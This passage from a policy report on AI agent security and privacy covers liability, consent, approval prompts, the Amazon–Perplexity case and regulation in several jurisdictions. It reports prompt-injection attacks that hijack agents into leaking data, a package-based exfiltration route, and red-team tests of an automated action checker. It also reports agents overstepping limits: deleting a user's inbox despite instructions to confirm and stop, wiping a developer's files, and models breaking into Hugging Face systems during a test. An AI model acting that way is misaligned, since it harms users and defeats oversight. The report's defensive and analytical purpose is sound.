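Stronger incentives could push small developers out of the market, because much of the cost of protection does not depend on a firm's size. In the invented example, a vendor with 1,000 customers could recover the $1 million by charging each of them $1,000 more a year, while one with 20 customers would need $50,000 more from each. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. In the NIST filings they reviewed, only ACT, an association of app developers, raised this directly, warning against guidance that assumes the resources of the largest companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect insurers to make voluntary security standards a condition of cover, which would make them hard for small firms to ignore.

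Small firms also have fewer ways to handle a loss. Large technology companies can set up their own insurance subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft have done, but a small vendor without insurance might go bankrupt. If a vendor with $1 million in assets causes a $10 million leak, it can pay at most a tenth of the loss, even if it is liable for all of it, and victims bear the rest.

Reducing the cost of protection for small vendors is better than exempting them from security requirements, which would leave their customers' data just as exposed. For example, a provider of agent-building software could include a tested recipient list and spread the cost of developing it across thousands of small vendors. An insurer could also set lighter requirements for an agent that can open only one address at a time than for one that can export a whole customer file.

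### Incident data, liability tests and certification studies

To set a premium, insurers need to know how often incidents happen and what they cost. If 4,000 purchasing agents ran for a year and 12 leaked data at an average cost of $400,000, the expected loss would be $1,200 per agent. Comparing losses across agent designs would show whether a recipient list justifies a discount. Insurers cannot calculate such a rate from Kenneally's 357 incidents, because nobody knows how many AI systems were running or how many failures stayed private.

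CSIS proposes an incident database at NIST, with voluntary reporting of routine failures and mandatory reporting of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Voluntary reporting would copy a US aviation scheme that removes names and gives people who report mistakes some protection from enforcement. The reports would show how agents fail, but to calculate rates, insurers would also need counts of agents in use and reliable reporting of losses. CSIS notes that Schwarcz and Wolff, despite their doubts about insurance, also want regulators to require standardised incident data. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS report and developed the system of licensed verifiers it recommends, but the case for incident data does not depend on that system.

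Researchers could test liability rules by comparing what vendors do before and after a change in who has to pay, much as Anderson compared banks. Connecticut plans to start a pilot in July 2027 that offers one opportunity. Licensed private bodies will verify AI systems, and companies will be able to use the verification as evidence in civil cases. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. Because participation is voluntary, careful companies may join first, which would make verification look more effective than it is. If more companies apply than the verifiers can handle, admitting them in random order would allow a fairer comparison. The evaluation should also count harm to outsiders, since a rule that reduces lawsuits may not reduce leaks.

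There is little evidence that certification changes what buyers choose. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who co-founded an AI security company, told Help Net Security that early adopters of technical security standards report faster procurement. To test whether certification affects purchasing, researchers could show business buyers the same agents with and without a certificate, vary the price and record which they choose. They could then test whether certified products are harder for an adaptive attacker to hijack than uncertified ones. If buyers pay more for certified agents that are no harder to hijack, vendors have a reason to pay for certification instead of better protection.

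## What users can authorise and what approval prompts achieve

A vendor can avoid the expense of a recipient list by making the agent ask its user before every action. These prompts give the user nominal control, but they reduce risk only if the user has the right to permit the action, understands what it will do and remains attentive after dozens of requests.

### Consent, authorisation and oversight

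Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of data about them. Authorisation gives an agent the power to act, for instance by connecting it to a mailbox or a bank card. Oversight is the ability to follow what the agent does and to step in. Products often bundle all three into one click on "Allow", but each can exist without the others. For example, someone who connects an agent to their mailbox authorises it to read every message. They may not have consented to the vendor storing those messages, and the people who wrote them have not consented to any of this. The user may also leave the agent working overnight, when nobody oversees it.

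Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's home address to one restaurant before finding a table at another. The user authorised the booking and might have agreed to share the address with the restaurant where they eat, but they never agreed to share it with one that had no table. They saw only the final confirmation. Even if software cancels the booking, it cannot retrieve the address.

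An agent would avoid some of this harm by asking about tables first and sending the address only to confirm a booking. If each restaurant has a one in four chance of having a free table, an agent that sends the address with every request discloses it to four restaurants on average, rather than one.

### When the user withdraws permission midway

Suppose a booking agent reserves a restaurant table for six and passes the guests' names and the user's address to a second agent that arranges taxis. Ten minutes later, the user cancels the evening's plans and withdraws permission.

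| Who holds the data | Effect of the withdrawal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | It stops, if its software checks permission before each step | Notes in its memory |
| Taxi agent | It stops only if someone tells it | Its copy of the names and address |
| Restaurant and taxi company | None, until the user asks them to delete the data | Their records, and any copies they passed on |

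Jenkins and colleagues warn that the second agent may carry on as if the consent still held, and that without a defined scope, consent can spread indefinitely. Short-lived tokens would partly help, because the taxi agent would soon need a new token for the user's accounts and the authorisation service would refuse it. But the taxi agent could still use what it had already copied, since tokens only control access to the accounts. To have every copy deleted, the system would need a list of who received what, and each recipient would have to cooperate or have a legal duty to delete.

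### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity in 2004 to explain why people object to some disclosures and not others. Under the theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting, which cover who sends and receives the information, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may be shared.

A diner who tells a restaurant about a nut allergy expects the kitchen to know. If the restaurant also told a life insurer, it would break the norms of the setting, even though the diner disclosed the allergy willingly. An agent could easily make a similar mistake if it found the allergy in a hospital letter that also mentions a pregnancy and forwarded the whole letter to the restaurant.

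The experts at the Valencia workshop disagreed about whether this theory works for agents. Some wanted to discard it because agents do not yet operate in a space with well-defined norms. One instruction may lead an agent to act in several settings at once, and agents help shape what people come to regard as normal. Others thought the theory's underlying intuition was sound and only its application had to change. Jenkins and colleagues do not resolve the dispute but call for new theory about how agents influence norms.

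Engineers have mostly adapted the theory. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training models to reason about which facts about a user are appropriate to share in a given task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can refuse if the assistant tries to fill in a personal form from work documents. Another design, AirGapAgent, sets a policy for each task that limits which user data an outside party can see.

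These designs work best where people already know the norms, as they do for restaurants and hospitals. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which describes AirGapAgent, points out that an attacker can also manipulate the context until a harmful action looks appropriate. For example, a message from a restaurant's supposed "allergy safety team" might ask for the full hospital letter. Separate credentials protect better against this, because a deceived agent still cannot use a booking credential to open medical files.

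The case for replacing the theory is stronger where no custom exists. Suppose two people's agents are arranging a meeting, and one person is free only because a job interview was cancelled. A human assistant would know not to mention the reason. It is less clear what an agent may reveal to another agent that remembers everything and deals with thousands of people. Researchers could ask many people to judge such exchanges, and broad agreement would suggest that usable norms already exist and that adapting the theory is enough.

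### Memory, inferred facts and bystanders

Memory makes agents more useful, but it also lets them use data for purposes other than the one for which someone shared it. A user who lets an agent read a calendar to book one dinner may not expect it to combine those entries with other data a year later. Deletion is also difficult, because if the user deletes a note about a nut allergy, the agent may still have a list of suitable restaurants that reveals it. An agent could label each note with its source, much as CaMeL labels values, so that deleting a source such as a hospital letter would also delete whatever the agent had derived from it.

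Jenkins and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter an agent's memory can distort its later behaviour. An approval that a user gave last month may then apply to an agent that is relying on false memories.

Inferred facts are a harder case because the user never discloses them. In the workshop's examples, an agent may learn something about a user's health when the user refuses its suggestion to go for a run, and about their eyesight from frequent requests to read messages aloud. A pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries can reveal when a home is empty. A consent form can list the data an agent collects, but not everything a model might infer from it. Lists of "sensitive" data, such as health records, miss these cases because each piece of information looks harmless.

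Bystanders have even less say. The five dinner guests did not choose the agent, and the user cannot consent on their behalf to a taxi company keeping their names. Jenkins and colleagues suggest group consent and negotiation protocols for agents acting for several people, but leave open whose consent should count when an agent affects someone who never used it. Asking every guest would mean more prompts, but the agent could avoid the problem by leaving their names out of the taxi request.

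### Can users protect themselves by approving each action?

The argument for approval prompts is that users know what they want, so they can reject the agent's next step if they dislike its description. But approval prompts can fall short on all four of the conditions for effective oversight that Jenkins and colleagues adapted from Sterz and colleagues: causal power, knowledge of the situation, authority to act and procedures to follow.

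An approval prompt lets the user control an action only if the software holds the action until the user answers. An instruction in the chat does not guarantee this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even if a refusal blocks one action, it may achieve little if the agent reaches the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

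Users often don't know what they are approving because prompts describe the technical step and not its consequence. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without prompting, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

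Users also lack authority over much of what an agent can access. A clerk may click "Allow" on an export of customer records without having the right to release them. A company can tell staff whom to call after they approve something they shouldn't have, but someone using an agent at home usually has no such instructions.

Jenkins and colleagues left out self-control, which was on Sterz and colleagues' original list. But when one person answers prompts all day, their attention may fail before anything else does.

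These gaps also affect who deserves blame. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an effective overseer must be morally responsible for the outcome, which requires knowledge as well as control. A user who approves a command they cannot understand lacks the knowledge to prevent the resulting harm and is not fully responsible for it. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. These findings describe feelings and do not establish who is liable. A vendor could still blame the user for approving the command after any accident, even when the prompt gave the user no real chance to prevent it.

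### What people do when agents ask

The most detailed measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

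Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting have little to do with security. They most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Watching also doesn't prevent fast mistakes, such as when an agent deleted a developer's working files in under two minutes.

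By summer 2026, many users had switched approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. When prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them.

A 97% approval rate could reflect careful review if nearly all the requests were safe. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude presents. But plans are easier to judge than commands, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another solution.

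In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

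The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Anthropic also sells the product and had a reason to justify changing its default. The test environment is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because it was equally artificial at the start and at the end.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

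The evidence is less clear outside coding. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these estimates from individual calls, without seeing the whole system. If the 0.8% is roughly right, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 calls, though someone would still have to recognise which actions were irreversible.

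### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Even an attentive user can only give an agent permissions they have themselves. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity, arguing that the assistant broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

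On 9 March 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive whether or not users had given the assistant access to their accounts.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision turned on how Comet works:

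1. The user gives the assistant a task in a browser on their own device.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser, and never Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the conclusion was legally and technically correct.

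The ruling does not establish that a user's permission is always enough. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that the court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before it. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead, in which case a permission that protects the vendor could expose the user to legal action.

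Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that a judge had trimmed the complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The lawsuit therefore continues without the injunction.

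Amazon has used its terms of service and technical blocking to keep out agents. In September it blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that the agent cannot see passwords. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further complaint that agents bypass Amazon's personalised shopping pages. Amazon's objections are therefore partly commercial, and a website's refusal to admit an agent is not a neutral judgement about security.

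Websites have a legitimate interest in knowing when an agent is at work. Amazon, for example, could let an identified agent browse freely but require the customer to confirm a purchase personally. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to ban. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Amazon tells 99 named automated visitors to stay off its site entirely. As long as agents that identify themselves are mainly shut out, vendors have a reason to let their agents pass as ordinary customers.

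### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only before taking an unexpected step. The booking agent might search for tables without asking, but stop before it gives an address to a company the user has never dealt with. They do not specify how unusual a step must be before the agent asks. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how users make such decisions so that software could make them on users' behalf. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and a system trained on approvals given out of fatigue would learn to permit too much.

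Anthropic's auto mode also reduces prompts. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Because repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent, the true success rate could still be about 4%. Apollo Research separately attacked auto mode's checking model directly. The model missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

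Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. He also describes an attack that he thinks no such check could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. He would rather run agents without access to anything harmful.

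Users could instead set the rules themselves. White's *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks* quotes Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic, who suggests letting people decide which kinds of access need a prompt. Yan tested a version of this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another had a model review the actions for them, and a third set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

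Participants who wrote rules were the least protected. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for those who approved each step, and 14.5 points lower than for the automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when prompted. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them up took time, and the total effort was not reliably lower.

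Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but it may have helped Yan's participants that they saw few prompts and that the prompts described everyday actions.

A fixed rule avoids fatigue only if it determines in advance whether an action is allowed. Jenkins and colleagues propose hard-coded gates around certain actions, leaving the agent to reason about the rest. For example, ordinary software could prevent a booking agent from ever sending a passport number, whatever the user clicks. Anthropic's "hard denies" are similarly meant to block sending code or secrets outside, but they are not fully deterministic because a model still determines whether an action is forbidden. Labelling actions correctly is also difficult. Yan's software,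 which used a language model to label tools by what they can do, matched people's main label for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools and their full set of labels for 69.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest replacing yes-or-no prompts with authentication for sensitive steps that a fixed rule cannot settle. For instance, the user might have to confirm the amount and recipient with a fingerprint on their phone before the agent pays a new company. A hijacked agent could not supply the fingerprint, and the interruption might make the user look more closely. But although a fingerprint proves who approved the payment, it does not prove that they understood it, and people could get used to this step too if it came up often.

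Processing data on the user's device would reduce the number of disclosures that need consent. For example, an agent could read the hospital letter on a phone and send the restaurant only the words "nut allergy". Jenkins and colleagues caution that this would not remove the need for consent or solve the problem of memory, and they report no tests of on-device processing or authentication.

A program that runs on the user's device can still send data elsewhere, as Comet does with its screenshots. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026. The suit alleges that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page after users had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim. Users cannot check it from the settings menu, but independent testers could by recording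 what the browser transmits with the setting on and off.

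## Legal duties and the parties they reach

Users who cannot check what an agent does with their data depend on someone with the legal power to find out. When an agent causes harm and nobody is accountable, critics often blame a "regulatory gap", which can mean four different things, each with a different remedy.

### Four kinds of regulatory gap

Sometimes no rule exists. If no law requires the purchasing agent's vendor to let buyers limit which records the agent opens, regulators have nothing to enforce until a legislature acts. In other cases a rule exists but applies to the wrong party. If the duty falls only on the wholesaler, regulators can fine the wholesaler but not the vendor that designed the product, so lawmakers would have to extend the duty to the vendor.

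A rule may also not apply yet, because legislators gave companies time to prepare. Companies then need to know when the rule takes effect and what to do until then. Lastly, a rule may already bind the right company, but no authority enforces it. More staff or better evidence might help in that case, but another law would not.

One law can leave several of these gaps, because it may work well against the wholesaler and not at all against the vendor.

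### EU rules and their dates

Suppose the wholesaler is in the European Union and rents its agent as an online service from a vendor, which uses another company's model. These are the main EU rules as they stood on 5 December 2026:

| EU rule | When it applies | Party it binds in the example | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | The wholesaler, and the vendor while it handles the wholesaler's data | Enforcement against agents has only begun; wrong party if a vendor just supplies software |
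| AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The model developer | Wrong party for limiting access to customer data |
| AI Act: transparency | Since 2 August 2026, with some older systems given until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | The vendor | No rule on leaks |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Nobody, because purchasing is not a high-risk use | No rule for this agent; not yet applicable to high-risk ones |
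| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Possibly nobody, because the agent is an online service | Possibly no rule |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design | From 11 December 2027 | Possibly nobody, for the same reason | Not yet applicable |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The vendor and makers of components | Not yet applicable; no rule on leaks alone |

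The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties had been due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, and older guides to the Act give those outdated dates. The earlier date in the table is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

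A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for some time. Since vendors update agents often, how long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change.

Under the omnibus, the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The one transparency extension gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark the text, images and sound they generate, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

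### What the wholesaler owes

Under the GDPR, the wholesaler is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. It must keep customer data secure, use no more of it than necessary, and report most breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of them. Giving an agent access to the whole customer file so it can find one address is hard to reconcile with the limit on data use.

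The wholesaler cannot avoid these duties by blaming the agent. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) confirms that a controller remains responsible however autonomously its agent acts. They describe the guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), as the first from an EU authority to focus on how agents work as well as on what they produce.

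The Spanish guide also adopts a simple test, the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive data.
- It takes autonomous action that affects people.

In October 2025, Meta turned an idea from the programmer Simon Willison into a rule for agents. A wholesaler's purchasing agent fails this test if it reads suppliers' emails, opens customer records and sends messages. The wholesaler could pass by removing any one of these abilities or by having a person check the combination. The test is guidance, not law, but it turns a general duty of security into a check that a small company can apply in an afternoon. Its weak point is the exception for human oversight, which a company could claim by using approval prompts that people barely read.

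The GDPR is therefore in force and applies to the right party, but the wholesaler may lack a product that allows it to comply. Controllers may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. In theory, the wholesaler should therefore reject an agent that must be given access to all the records or none, but it may be unable to tell which vendors' guarantees are adequate.

Under the AI Act, the wholesaler is a "deployer", but the Act adds little to its duties in this case. The requirements on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity apply to high-risk systems, a category that does not include ordering furniture. Postponing those requirements therefore makes no difference to this agent, which they would not cover even in 2028.

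That could change if the wholesaler let the agent decide which private customers may buy on credit. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer. From December 2027, the wholesaler would have to document and test the system, even though it cannot inspect the model.

### What the agent vendor owes

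The GDPR applies to the vendor only if the vendor handles personal data. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that a service that processes personal data to run an agent is typically a "processor", meaning it acts on a controller's behalf. A processor must secure the data and tell the controller about breaches. Our vendor is probably a processor because it runs the agent online.

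It is less obvious who is a controller and who is a processor when an agent calls other companies' services. Badin reports in *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* that these cases need specific analysis and that the controller must document where data goes. For example, if the agent looks up a supplier in another organisation's register, that organisation may be a separate controller. White adds that agents blur the line between controller and processor because they make decisions with little human input.

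The clearest case of a rule that addresses the wrong party arises when a vendor sells the same agent as software for the wholesaler's own computers. The vendor might then never handle the customer data, in which case it would be neither controller nor processor. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design but only encourages manufacturers to help. The vendor would therefore owe the wholesaler's customers nothing under the GDPR, even though it chose to offer the agent access to either all the records or none.

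The vendor is the provider under the AI Act, so it has to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and mark generated text in a way software can detect. Neither measure would have stopped the criminal's price list.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that connects to a network. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours and send details of severe incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Nannini and colleagues note that an agent supplied purely as a web service may fall outside the act. The vendor might therefore have to report an attack on an agent that customers install, but not the same attack on an agent they open in a browser.

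It is also unclear whether a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions counts as a "vulnerability". If it does, each new successful prompt injection might require a report. Otherwise, authorities may hear only about faults in the surrounding software.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software. It also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. That would help a claimant who cannot see the manufacturer's logs.

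However, the directive compensates individuals only for death or injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. It does not cover an invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but probably not if it leaked their address. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the directive with a financial agent whose advice, based on stale data, costs a client money, but the directive does not appear to cover that loss either.

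The wholesaler's customers would have to rely on the GDPR instead. It entitles them to compensation from the controller, and from a processor that broke its own duties.

Nannini and colleagues identify a gap in EU law for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act can require protection against attackers for these agents, but no EU law requires the manufacturer to ensure beforehand that they will not harm people in normal operation. One example of this gap is the coding agent that deleted a developer's working files with no attacker involved.

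### What the model developer and email provider owe

The AI Act regulates the model separately from the agent. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and pass information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them against attack, protect them from theft or tampering, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026).

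Better testing may make a model harder to hijack, but it does not give the developer control over what the wholesaler's agent can open. A developer's duty to test therefore cannot replace a duty on the vendor.

The email provider must secure its own service and the personal data it handles. No rule in the table clearly requires it to recognise when an agent is using an authorised account to send a file on a stranger's instructions.

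### How data protection authorities are using existing law

Authorities have begun to apply the GDPR to agents without waiting for new legislation. Ireland's regulator, the DPC, supervises many global technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC expected more cases involving agents.

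On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read. The companies committed not to do so after the regulator objected. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on users and on the people who write to them, who probably do not know that an agent is reading their messages.

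This is good evidence that an old law can change the design of a new product before harm occurs. Conditions were favourable, though, because the regulator was dealing with a few large companies and knew what they were planning. Thousands of wholesalers with badly configured agents would be much harder to supervise. The statement also concerns training, not hijacking, and it names no company and announces no fine.

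Nannini and colleagues see a further duty in the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. An agent that reads an inbox to draft replies processes the content of messages, so its vendor has to consider the directive as well as the GDPR.

Other authorities have so far mainly issued warnings and guidance. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that autonomous agents with broad access can create serious security and privacy risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. In Brussels in November, data protection authorities from around the world adopted a resolution on agents. The resolution emphasizes existing duties and human oversight and sets no new deadlines, according to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*.

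The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar view in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), but acknowledges that agents raise novel legal questions, such as how to secure data when an agent's permissions keep changing. Companies therefore know that the law applies to agents but do not always know how it applies. The office plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

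### The United States

American regulators rely mainly on general consumer protection law and state law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. If the vendor had advertised that its agent could not send customer data to strangers, the leak would show that the claim was deceptive.

Without such a promise, the commission would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The wholesaler's customers could hardly avoid a leak from an agent they had never heard of, but the vendor might dispute how much harm a leaked delivery address causes.

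California's privacy law restricts the use of personal information for purposes that consumers would not reasonably expect. National Law Review's *The BR Privacy & Security Download* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general relied on this rule in an inquiry into prices based on personal data. The rule is not limited to pricing, so it could also apply to an agent that reuses customer records for an unrelated task. Californians can also sue over some data breaches, but a breach of only names and delivery addresses would not qualify, because the stolen data must include certain details, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

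Agency law determines when an employer is liable for what an employee or representative does. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholars appear to agree that AI agents cannot be agents in this legal sense. Some have suggested applying the doctrine more readily as systems become more autonomous, while others think doing so would add confusion. A business that uses an AI agent therefore cannot assume that a court would treat the software like an employee who disobeyed instructions.

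The newest federal commitments are aimed at frontier models, the most capable ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The companies have to choose auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are not due until 31 January 2027.

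The accord could improve agent security indirectly if auditors examine how easily attackers can hijack a model or how a company controls its own agents, but it places no duty on the vendor of the purchasing agent or on the wholesaler.

Congress has enacted none of the three main proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their relevance to agents differs:

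| Proposal | Main feature | Relevance to agent security and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Indirect, through testing of models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Indirect, and only before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Direct for some harms to outsiders |

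The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems of agents. It might have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It is less certain whether a leak by a hijacked agent counts as an "unintended action" of the model, because the model followed the instructions in the criminal's text. None of the proposals focuses on deployers that give ordinary agents too much access. Even if Congress passed all three, the gap in American law would remain for most business agents.

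### Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before use, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. This advice applies to the wholesaler and suits its problem well. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces penalties only if it also breaks a law.

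China has both binding cybersecurity law and policy on agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that amendments to its Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI from 1 January 2026 and extended the law's reach abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs a system under which companies file details of certain algorithms.

In May 2026, China issued implementation opinions on the "standardized development of intelligent agents" (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Documents of this type normally set a direction for ministries and industry and leave detailed duties to later rules. China has a policy that names agents, but the penalties are in a separate law.

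Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that parts of the EU, American and Chinese frameworks are incompatible. A vendor that sells in all three markets therefore cannot just follow the strictest rule, and may need different designs for different markets.

### Whether agents need new law

Jenkins and colleagues argue that the law already covers AI agents. They say Europe has the necessary kinds of duty and now needs to make them workable.

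Nannini and colleagues offer a practical method for this. A vendor lists every tool its agent can use and asks four questions about each:

1. Does it process personal data?
2. Does it connect to a "smart" product or a related service?
3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

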